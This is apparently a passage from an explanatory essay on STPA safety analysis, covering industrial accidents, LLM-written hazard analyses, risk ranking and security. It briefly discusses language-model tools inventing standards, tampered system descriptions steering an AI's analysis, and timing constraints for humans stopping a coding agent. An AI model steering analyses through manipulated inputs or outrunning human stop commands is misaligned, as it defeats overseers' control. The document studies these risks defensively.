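A 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, shows the difference this makes. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warmed it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that reacted with the catalyst pellets inside and produced gas. An automatic system then closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, as its designers intended, but this also trapped the gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief valves, and the reactor exploded. Leveson, who analysed the accident with CAST, points out that none of the protective devices failed.

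Suppose an analyst had carried out an STPA beforehand and drawn only the operators and the process control software. With three control actions each, that makes 24 cells. One would describe the operators adding heat when the reactor is already too hot, which is what happened. The analyst could have filled in the other 23 with equal care and sensibly recommended better training, more temperature sensors and an automatic stop.

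The catalyst would not have appeared in any cell. Scientists had once shown that it did not react with ethylbenzene, but its composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the test. The small diagram leaves out the people responsible for managing such changes, so the analyst would never have to ask when it is dangerous to approve a new catalyst without testing it. It also leaves out the government inspectors, who mainly checked that the company had the right written procedures, with a few spot checks on whether anyone followed them.

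Leveson's own diagram includes both the managers and the inspectors. Including them might still not have been enough, because the operators, the designers and the company's hazard analysts all believed that a runaway reaction was impossible. An analyst who shared this belief would have had no reason to treat warming the reactor with ethylbenzene as dangerous. STPA does encourage the analyst to ask what a belief is based on and what feedback would correct it. There was evidence against this belief, because the changed catalyst had already caused similar incidents at other Shell plants.

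A hazard analysis can be long and still be incomplete. Leveson describes a fertiliser plant where an experienced team using HAZOP produced 436 recommended actions, which independent reviewers checked. The list omitted the need to cut off a gas supply when one of the units shut down, and the omission contributed to a hydrogen fire. Leveson uses the case to argue for STPA over HAZOP, but the same caution applies to STPA.

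Asking outsiders what is missing from the diagram, as in the workshops on the Dutch welfare algorithm, helps more than rechecking the cells. A team can also list the controllers it deliberately left out, so that readers know where the analysis stops.

### Fifty hours or five months

The two engineers in the Google pilot study that Mylius cites spent about 800 hours on their STPA, if "part-time" means half of their hours. On that estimate, the analysis would have saved more work than it took if each of the four major incidents it might have prevented took up more than 200 hours, which is not much for an outage at a large company. But this assumes the company would have acted on the findings at the time, and the engineers were judging with hindsight which incidents the fixes would have prevented.

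Google has since used the method widely. It says it began training in 2021 with a class of 40 volunteers and later developed its own courses. One instructor in Klein, Barroso and Holthaus, *STPA for Software Workshop*, has spent five years applying STPA and CAST to dozens of the company's critical software systems. The cost of an STPA therefore includes training, although a large company can spread this over many projects.

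In *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, Klein (2025) says that using STPA during design has prevented major incidents at Google and saved "countless engineering hours". Klein gives no figure for the hours, and nobody can observe an incident that was prevented. In slides for an October conference, Klein (2025) supports early analysis with a chart of how the cost of a fix changes from design to production. Klein describes the chart in a footnote as a "coarse characterization" adapted from Thomas's course materials, so it doesn't measure Google's own savings. Google has kept using STPA for five years, though, so it presumably finds the method worth the effort.

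A much smaller analysis is possible. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes an STPA of a company's programme for selecting staff training materials on generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, or roughly 50 person-hours in total. The presentation describes the result as accurate but not exhaustive. The control structure included only four groups of people, and the worst outcome was presumably bad training, so an analysis of a hospital's sepsis alert would be much less complete after the same amount of work.

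People who work on machine learning worry about the time an STPA takes. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies who assess or manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning products. The interviewers asked about their current work, introduced STPA and FMEA, and asked how they might use them. Rismani and colleagues concluded that both methods could give risk assessment a structure it lacks, but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace.

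These were first impressions, as the participants had not tried either method on a product. Only two of the 30 were engineers. Most of the others were researchers, advisers or managers, who would probably be more willing to add an analysis than the developers whose release it delays. An earlier study of eight participants, which Rismani and colleagues cite, also found that the pace of development was an obstacle, as were a lack of incentives and a tendency to underestimate the effort of building a robust system.

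The complaint is about both the hours of work and how long the analysis takes to finish. The team that analysed the training programme spent fifty hours on it, little more than one person's working week, but took four months to complete them. A product that changes every three weeks would have had five or six new versions by then. Meeting every day would solve this problem, but the analysis would still take as many hours. Traceability reduces the work in later rounds, as long as the team notices what an update has changed.

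### 1,159 hazards for less than two dollars

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, propose to cut the effort by letting a language model do much of the writing. They argue that STPA in its usual form is too slow for rapid software development and that most developers lack the expertise. Their example is a chat assistant that recommends hiking trails, and the model is OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024:

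| Step | With the model's help | Left to people |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholders | 20 groups, including local businesses | Which ones to analyse |
| Losses | 145 | – |
| Hazards | 1,159, merged into 50 | How finely to merge them |
| New controllers | 10 to 15 designs for each hazard | Which hazards to pursue, and which designs to use |
| Unsafe control actions and loss scenarios | Suggestions from a checklist | Which controllers to revise |

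GPT-4o produced the hazards in a few minutes for less than two dollars. Some of the results were useful. Hong and colleagues write that they would not have thought of the assistant recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas. Later in the analysis they realised that their plan for monitoring the assistant had no procedure to make sure anyone looked at the dashboard.

Some of the 50 hazards are missing solutions, which Leveson and Thomas's rules do not count as hazards. One is that the system "lacks a centralized dashboard" for monitoring, and another is that it does not support customisation by users. A team that starts from entries like these has already chosen its remedies. Fifty is also far more than the seven to ten hazards that Leveson and Thomas recommend, although Hong and colleagues deliberately searched broadly.

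Using a language model shifts much of the work from writing to reading. Spending one minute on each of the 1,159 hazards would take more than 19 hours, and a design team would have to read at least 500 suggested controllers to cover all 50 merged hazards. The researchers developed controllers for only three of those 50. Carlucci and colleagues had the same problem with their roughly 250 machine-written scenarios.

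Hong and colleagues' position paper has one example, which they judged themselves. They did not have a safety engineer analyse the trail assistant for comparison, so the paper can't show how many important hazards the model missed.

### Analysing the analyst

A program that writes hazard analyses can cause harm too, for instance by citing a safety standard that does not exist. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues built such a program and did an STPA of it, which they call a "meta-STPA" (*Who Analyses the Analyser?*, 2026).

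In their tool, a language model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary code then creates an empty slot for every combination of control action and UCA type, and the model has to fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. This prevents the model from skipping a combination, but any controller it left out of the control structure gets no slots.

In one test, a model's answers for eight slots in the table broke off midway, and the tool recorded them as "not applicable". Tetteh and colleagues count this as a success because the log shows what happened, but someone who read only the full table could easily take "not applicable" as a judgement that these actions were safe.

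For the meta-STPA, the controllers are the language model, the automatic checks, a component that compares several models' answers, a gate that decides whether a report can leave the tool, and the engineer on duty. The analysis led from unsafe control actions to rules for the tool:

| What could go wrong | Rule |
|---|---|
| Nobody records a call to the model | Log every call |
| The tool emails a report that still contains errors | Block it until the errors are gone or an engineer gives a written reason |
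| The rules change between two runs | Record which version each run used |
| Someone has tampered with the system description to steer the analysis | Treat the description as untrusted |

These are among eight governance principles for the machinery around the model. Another 21 tool principles concern what the model writes. It must give every constraint a condition that someone can test, for example, and it must not invent standards or describe its analysis as complete. (The *STPA Handbook*'s sentence about all potential causal factors might not have passed.)

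Tetteh and colleagues used 20 requests designed to provoke bad answers, such as made-up citations, to test whether the rules change the model's behaviour. They scored each answer from 0 to 2. The average was 1.03 with no rules, 1.05 with a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 1.85 with the 21 tool principles. Specific instructions worked better than general ones, but this is partly because they wrote both the principles and the scoring guide, so the model's instructions were close to the marking scheme. Adding the eight governance principles made no significant difference, which is expected because a log or an export gate does not change how a model answers a single question.

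In another test, the tool analysed its own design. Two strong models together mentioned 18 of the 21 tool principles and all eight governance principles, while a weaker pair mentioned 12 tool principles and three governance principles. Tetteh and colleagues take this as evidence that the principles can be derived from the design. But the models' instructions included the principles, so the result is much less surprising. The same instructions produced almost no governance principles in an analysis of a car's emergency brake, which shows that the models were not just copying. The best evidence for a real derivation is that the weaker pair mentioned six governance principles in one run without any instructions, and only three with the full set.

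That result also contradicted an earlier run, in which stronger instructions had produced more principles. Tetteh and colleagues reported that this pattern disappeared when they repeated the experiment with fixed settings. Much of the remaining variation was noise between runs. A researcher who had stopped after the first run would have published a sampling accident as a finding about the rules.

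### Repeatable machines

Language models can be far more consistent than the 30 human analysts. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced exactly 128 UCAs for the tool in each of three runs and covered the same principles every time. Different models, however, produced very different amounts of analysis from the same description and instructions:

| System | Shortest analysis | Longest analysis |
|---|---|---|
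| Hardware (average of a brake, an infusion pump and a drone) | 45 UCAs | 183 UCAs |
| The analysis tool itself | 48 UCAs | 248 UCAs |

A company that always used the same model would get stable results and might never find out that another model lists four or five times as many dangers. Nobody checked how many entries were correct, important or duplicates, so it is unclear whether the longer lists are better.

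It is hard even to measure how far two of these analyses agree. The tool's first version compared the identifiers of items, so it reported total disagreement when two models used different names for the same controller. Tetteh and colleagues replaced this with a comparison of the words in each item. They then tried a program that compares meanings, which matched another 43 to 61 percentage points of the items, depending on the type. Some tests of human analysts avoid the problem by giving everyone the same list of factors, but anyone comparing freely written hazards has to decide when two sentences describe the same danger.

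The analysis also depends on how the system is described. Tetteh and colleagues described the same tool in 66 words and in 490 words. The weaker pair of models mentioned four of the eight governance principles when given the short description and all eight when given the long one. The short description omitted the component that compares models, and the resulting analysis left out the principle about comparing models. A model that has only a written description can't observe the hospital and notice, for example, that the nurses' station is empty. The person who writes the description therefore makes many of the same choices as the analyst who draws the diagram, perhaps without realising that they matter.

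No safety engineers scored the tool's analyses, and Tetteh and colleagues call this the most important check still to be done. They measured coverage by searching the text for certain patterns of words, and the results agreed only moderately with those from a language model acting as judge. The study therefore provides little evidence of how many real dangers the tool would find. Newer models may well find more than the ones tested, since the stronger pair did much better than the weaker one.

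Researchers could find out by including a language model alongside the human teams in a fair test against real failures, but they would have to use incidents that have never been publicly reported. The model's training data probably includes many accounts of the Uber collision and the Moerdijk explosion, so the model could recall the right causes without analysing anything.

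## Can STPA results be ranked or given probabilities, and what changes when there is an attacker?

After an STPA, a team has to decide which of perhaps 200 unsafe control actions to deal with first. Engineers usually decide by *risk*, meaning the severity of an event combined with its likelihood. STPA links every unsafe control action to a loss, so the team can judge its severity, but none of the four steps produces a likelihood.

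### Why STPA leaves out probabilities

STPA deliberately leaves out probabilities. They suit *stochastic* events, which vary at random but follow a measurable pattern. Valves of one type wear out at a fairly steady rate, so an engineer can count past failures and expect a similar number next year. Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people do not behave like this. A design error in a program is there from the first day and produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions occur.

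Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, accepts that probability estimates cause little controversy when a system resembles earlier ones and good records exist. Problems arise when the technology or its use is new. The Boeing 787 batteries in the earlier smoke-clearing example malfunctioned at almost 400 times the estimated rate over the first 52,000 flight hours. But batteries are hardware, so the case doesn't support the claim about software and people. Leveson also cites studies in which several groups assessed the same system and calculated very different frequencies. Probability estimates therefore share STPA's weakness of depending on who does the analysis.

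Leveson's *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019) has an example closer to the dispute. A *risk matrix* is a grid with severity along one side and likelihood along the other. The official assessors of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, which is a medium risk on the standard American military grid. They had relied on duplicate hardware and careful programming. Neither protects a crew flying in poor visibility if the displays work as designed but show too little, and an STPA of the helicopter included such a scenario. Leveson calls this evidence anecdotal, and it comes from projects in which she and her colleagues used their own method.

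The argument that software and people have no stable failure rate is strongest for one-off decisions. Nobody can count how often the refund shop's manager approves a tenfold increase in volume without enough reviewers. The argument is weaker for repeated decisions, because a program can have a measurable failure rate for a particular mix of claims. Suppose a program misreads every refund claim written in Dutch. If 1% of claims are in Dutch, the shop can measure a 1% error rate month after month. If the shop opens a branch in Amsterdam, the rate might jump to 20% overnight without any change to the software.

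The same goes for AI models, whose error rates developers routinely measure, and for human reviewers, whom a company can test with planted errors. A team that has such figures should use them and record the conditions under which they hold.

Even so, a company with money for ten fixes must pick them from a list of hundreds, and a regulator must decide whom to inspect first. A manager who fixes one of two equally severe and equally expensive problems first is acting as if it were the likelier one, even if nobody has estimated a probability. Leveson agrees that somebody has to select what to check, because nobody can check everything. An order of priority is enough for the manager and the regulator, but an insurer setting a premium needs an expected cost in money, which an STPA can't supply. Carlucci and colleagues declined even to rank the coding agent's hazards without a company's incident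 records.

### Four ways to rank

STPA results can be ranked by the **severity of the linked loss**. Stakeholders rank the losses, and each hazard and unsafe control action takes the rank of the worst loss it can lead to. This needs no new data. But STPA assumes worst-case conditions, so in a hospital or an aircraft a large share of the hazards and unsafe control actions can lead to a death and will share the top rank.

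**Number of hazards.** A team could also rank unsafe control actions by how many hazards each can lead to. The count depends heavily on how the analyst divided up the hazards. In the refund shop, which had only one hazard, every unsafe control action would score one. A vague entry can also outrank a precise one, as "define objective function" would in the study of drug-abuse scores.

**Strength of the controls.** Leveson suggests replacing likelihood with a judgement of how well designers can control each cause:

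| Rank | What the designers can do | Example from the refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eliminate the cause | The software cannot release a flagged refund before someone decides |
| 2 | Make it rarer through design | The agent slows down as the queue grows |
| 3 | Detect it and limit the harm | An alarm tells the manager that the queue is too long |
| 4 | Rely on training and procedures | The manager learns to ask about the queue |

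A severe scenario with only training to prevent it then ranks highest. Ranking this way is useful early in a project, when designers know what they could build but have no failure data. It assumes that stronger controls make a loss less likely, which is reasonable for a single scenario. It can mislead when comparing scenarios, because a weakly controlled cause may still be very rare.

**A risk priority number.** In FMEA, analysts often multiply their scores for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection. Kim, Lundteigen and colleagues (2021), in *Utilization of risk priority number to systems-theoretic process analysis*, adapted the idea to STPA. Berger (2024), in *STPA Guide*, a manual from the Finnish research centre VTT, explains how to use it. The factors differ from those in FMEA, and each gets a score from 1 to 5:

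$$\text{UCA score} = \text{severity} \times \text{time to respond} \times \text{knowledge}$$

$$\text{scenario score} = \text{UCA score} \times \text{likelihood} \times \text{knowledge}$$

A high score for time means the loss follows quickly, and a high score for knowledge means the analyst knows little. The analyst drops low-scoring UCAs before step 4 and writes scenarios only for the rest. Berger found that this did not reduce the total work, which moved to estimating scores, but that the ranking helped when engineers used the results.

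Giving ignorance a high score is sensible, but it doesn't help when analysts are confident and wrong. At Moerdijk, the people who thought a runaway reaction impossible would probably have scored their knowledge as strong. They could then have dropped the heating of the reactor from the analysis before step 4 because of its low score.

### When multiplication misleads

Scores from 1 to 5 are *ordinal*, which means that they give an order but not a distance. A severity of 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose the refund shop uses the three FMEA factors and defines its scores like this:

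| Score | Cost of one event | How often it happens | Share that gets past the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €100 | Once a century | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | €1,000 | Once in ten years | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | €10,000 | Once a year | 1 in 100 |
| 4 | €100,000 | Ten times a year | 1 in 10 |
| 5 | €1 million | 100 times a year | All |

In the first scenario, a faulty update makes the agent approve every claim over a weekend. This happens once a century, no check would stop it, and it would cost a million euros. In the second, the agent tries once a year to pay a batch of refunds twice. The double payment would cost 10,000 euros, but the checks stop it 99 times out of 100.

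| Scenario | Scores | Product | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update | 5, 1, 5 | 25 | €10,000 |
| Double payment | 3, 3, 3 | 27 | €100 |

The double payment ranks first, although the faulty update costs a hundred times as much on average. Adding the scores would give the right order here (11 for the update, 9 for the double payment), because each step on every scale represents a tenfold increase. With labels such as "minor" and "major", nobody knows how large the steps are, so neither adding nor multiplying is sure to give the right order.

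*A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ranks 318 unsafe control actions in the operation of electric aircraft that take off vertically, and gives 110 of them high priority. One axis of its matrix is severity, from 1 to 20, multiplied by the rank of the controller, from 1 for the aircraft's commander to 6 for the regulator. For example, an aerodrome might keep an aircraft waiting in the air until its battery runs out. This scores 60, which is 20 for total fatalities multiplied by 3 for the aerodrome.

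An unsafe action by the commander that kills everybody scores 20 × 1 = 20. An unsafe action by the regulator that causes the partial loss of a transport mission scores 4 × 6 = 24, so it ranks higher on this axis. The regulator's decisions affect more flights, but the ranks from 1 to 6 do not measure how many more.

The other axis, expert judgement, may correct some of these results. Experts scored each action on five criteria, such as how hard it is to detect. El Badaoui and colleagues then varied the scores at random by up to 10%, a thousand times, to see whether the ranking was stable. This is a mild test because most of the scores run from 1 to 3, so two experts who disagree at all differ by far more than 10%.

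Leveson warns that ordinal scales cannot support sophisticated calculations, but the same article describes a NASA project that combined such scores into weighted averages to compare designs for space missions. It is safer to sort the results without arithmetic, first by severity and then, where severity is equal, by strength of controls. A team that has measured frequencies can use those in calculations.

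### From scenario to stress test

A team can also rank loss scenarios by how close the system already is to violating a safety constraint. To do this, the team turns each scenario into a stress test. It identifies the quantities that determine whether the scenario happens, finds the values at which the system violates the constraint, and measures how far current operation is from those values.

Leveson and Thomas give a suitable constraint from TCAS, which warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them how to avoid it. TCAS had to work in traffic of up to 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, or 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. The designers assumed that traffic might reach this density by 1990 and would not exceed it for 20 years after that. The variable is traffic density, and the limit is 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. If the busiest area now has 16, traffic can grow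 by half before it reaches the limit, which would take a little over eight years at 5% growth a year.

The number in a requirement is the limit of what the designers promised, and the system may still work beyond it. A proper stress test would simulate increasingly dense traffic until TCAS gave late or conflicting advice.

Most scenarios have more than one variable, and a team that changes them one at a time can miss the breaking point. Take the late stop command in the coding-agent study. Suppose a warning takes $w$ minutes to reach a person, who needs $p$ minutes to decide, and other systems start to use the agent's code after $u$ minutes. The constraint is

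$$w + p < u.$$

With invented figures, the results might be:

| Case | $w + p$ | $u$ | Does the constraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 30 + 15 = 45 | 60 | Yes |
| Warnings arrive ten minutes later | 40 + 15 = 55 | 60 | Yes |
| Other systems use the code six minutes sooner | 30 + 15 = 45 | 54 | Yes |
| Both changes | 40 + 15 = 55 | 54 | No |

Different teams could make the two changes, and each could correctly report that its own change was safe.

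Some scenarios have no obvious variable to measure. The hospital with the empty nurses' station could still raise a practice alert at 3 a.m. and time how long a nurse takes to respond.

### Indicators to monitor

A stress test gives the distance to the limit on one day. To notice when the distance shrinks, a company needs an indicator. Leveson and Thomas derive indicators from the assumptions behind the safety controls. For each one, the team records the assumption, how and when to check it, and what to do if it no longer holds:

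| Field | Entry for the late stop command |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Staff can stop the agent before other systems use its code |
| How to check | Compare the time from warning to decision with the time until the code is in use |
| When to check | Every week, and after each new model or change to the release process |
| Action | If the margin falls below ten minutes, hold the agent's code until staff have checked it |

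The new model is what Leveson and Thomas call a *signpost*, an event that triggers a check. Signposts keep the checking manageable because many assumptions can fail only after a particular kind of change.

The 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, shows why somebody has to be responsible for these checks. The pilots received conflicting instructions from TCAS and air traffic control. The designers had assumed that two controllers would be on duty, that pilots would follow TCAS in a conflict, and that airlines would train them to do so. But the control centre had been working with one controller at night for some time, and the airline had not been giving the training for a long time. Both facts were available before the collision, but apparently nobody had the job of checking, or nobody did it.

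Checks help only if someone acts on what they find. Two years before the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, an audit found many of the plant's safety devices inoperable or inadequate, and the company did not make sure that anyone fixed them. According to Leveson, when the plant switched off the refrigeration for its toxic chemical, it also raised the temperature at which the alarm sounded. The company therefore lost its early warning just when it needed one. Writing down the limit and the response in advance makes this harder, because a manager who wants to move the limit has to overrule a recorded decision.

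### Claims in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety constraint can become a claim in the safety case, and the loss scenarios become objections to address with evidence. For the refund shop, the claim might be "no flagged refund goes out before a person has decided on it". In one loss scenario, the timer releases refunds when the queue is long. As evidence against this, the shop could run the system at several times its normal volume and show that every flagged refund stays on hold.

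The safety case should also include the indicator. If the claim depends on four reviewers being at work, the safety case should give that number and require the shop to slow the agent when one is away. The shop should also list the dangers it has accepted. The TCAS documents, for example, record that the system gives no protection against aircraft without a working transponder, the device that reports an aircraft's position to others.

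The claim "We have controlled every scenario in the STPA" covers only the scenarios the team listed, so the safety case should also name the controllers that the team left out and the people who looked for omissions.

### Adding deliberate causes

*Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) introduced STPA-Sec, which extends STPA to losses that somebody causes on purpose. The analyst identifies losses, hazards and unsafe control actions as before, and adds deliberate causes when writing the loss scenarios. Young and Leveson start with the states in which an attack could do harm, because a company can change its own system but has little influence over who attacks it. Security teams often start instead with the possible attackers and their techniques.

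The Stuxnet malware, which damaged industrial centrifuges, fits this approach. The control system's process model showed the centrifuges turning more slowly than they were, and the system commanded them to speed up when they were already at maximum speed. The unsafe control action is the same whether a sensor broke or an attacker falsified its reading. A mechanical limit on the speed would prevent the damage in either case.

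The cause still matters for some remedies. A second sensor of the same type protects well against a random fault, but an attacker who can falsify one reading may well be able to falsify both. An analyst who treats accidents and attacks alike in step 4 could choose a control that works for only one of them.

Berger lists many later variants, including one for privacy, one that brings back estimates of likelihood, and one that combines STPA with a notation for drawing safety cases. For beginners, Berger recommends a version that labels each cause as accidental or intentional, which would draw attention to the problem with the second sensor. Leveson (2020), in *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, also argues for analysing safety and security together, and for a view of security that goes beyond protecting information and keeping intruders out.

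Recent work on AI also considers deliberate causes. For example, Tetteh and colleagues treat every system description as untrusted. Asking for a longer description can fill in what an author carelessly left out, but it can't correct what a dishonest author changed. Mylius's study of an AI agent inside a company concentrated on the loss of intellectual property, which can result from theft or an accident.

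### An opponent who adapts

STPA's worst-case rule is convenient when there is an attacker, because the analyst lists a dangerous action if an attack could cause it, without estimating how often anyone will try. Past frequencies are a poor guide when a person decides whether to attack, but they still have some use. Carlucci and colleagues point out that analysts of cyber misuse can divide an attack into standard steps, using a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and can draw on decades of records to estimate each step. For loss of control over AI, there is no such catalogue, and there are no past catastrophes from which to estimate a frequency.

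The rule does not help with an opponent who responds to the defences. Suppose three unrelated faults each cause ten wrong refunds a month. If the shop repairs one, the total falls from 30 to 20. Now suppose that a fraudster can exploit any of three weaknesses, with success rates $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ of 50%, 45% and 40%, and picks the best. The fraudster's success rate is

$$\max(s_1, s_2, s_3) = 50\%.$$

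If the shop closes the first weakness, the fraudster moves to the second, and the rate falls only to 45%. Ranking the first weakness highest is correct, but the shop gains little until it has also dealt with the others.

STPA-Sec can list all three weaknesses, but it has no step for predicting the fraudster's next move. A team can partly make up for this by adding each new constraint to the control structure and repeating steps 3 and 4. It can also draw the attacker as a controller, with goals, feedback and a process model, and then ask what the attacker can learn from the company's responses. The team still has to imagine the attacker's choices, so it would help to have other people play the attacker against a test version of the system.

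An attacker also changes what a stress test result means. A system may be eight years of ordinary growth away from its limit, but someone who can create traffic on purpose might reach that limit in a day. The indicators need protection too. Carlucci and colleagues warn that a company could expose sensitive information about its defences by publishing in full its detailed figures on monitoring coverage or exceptions to restrictions.
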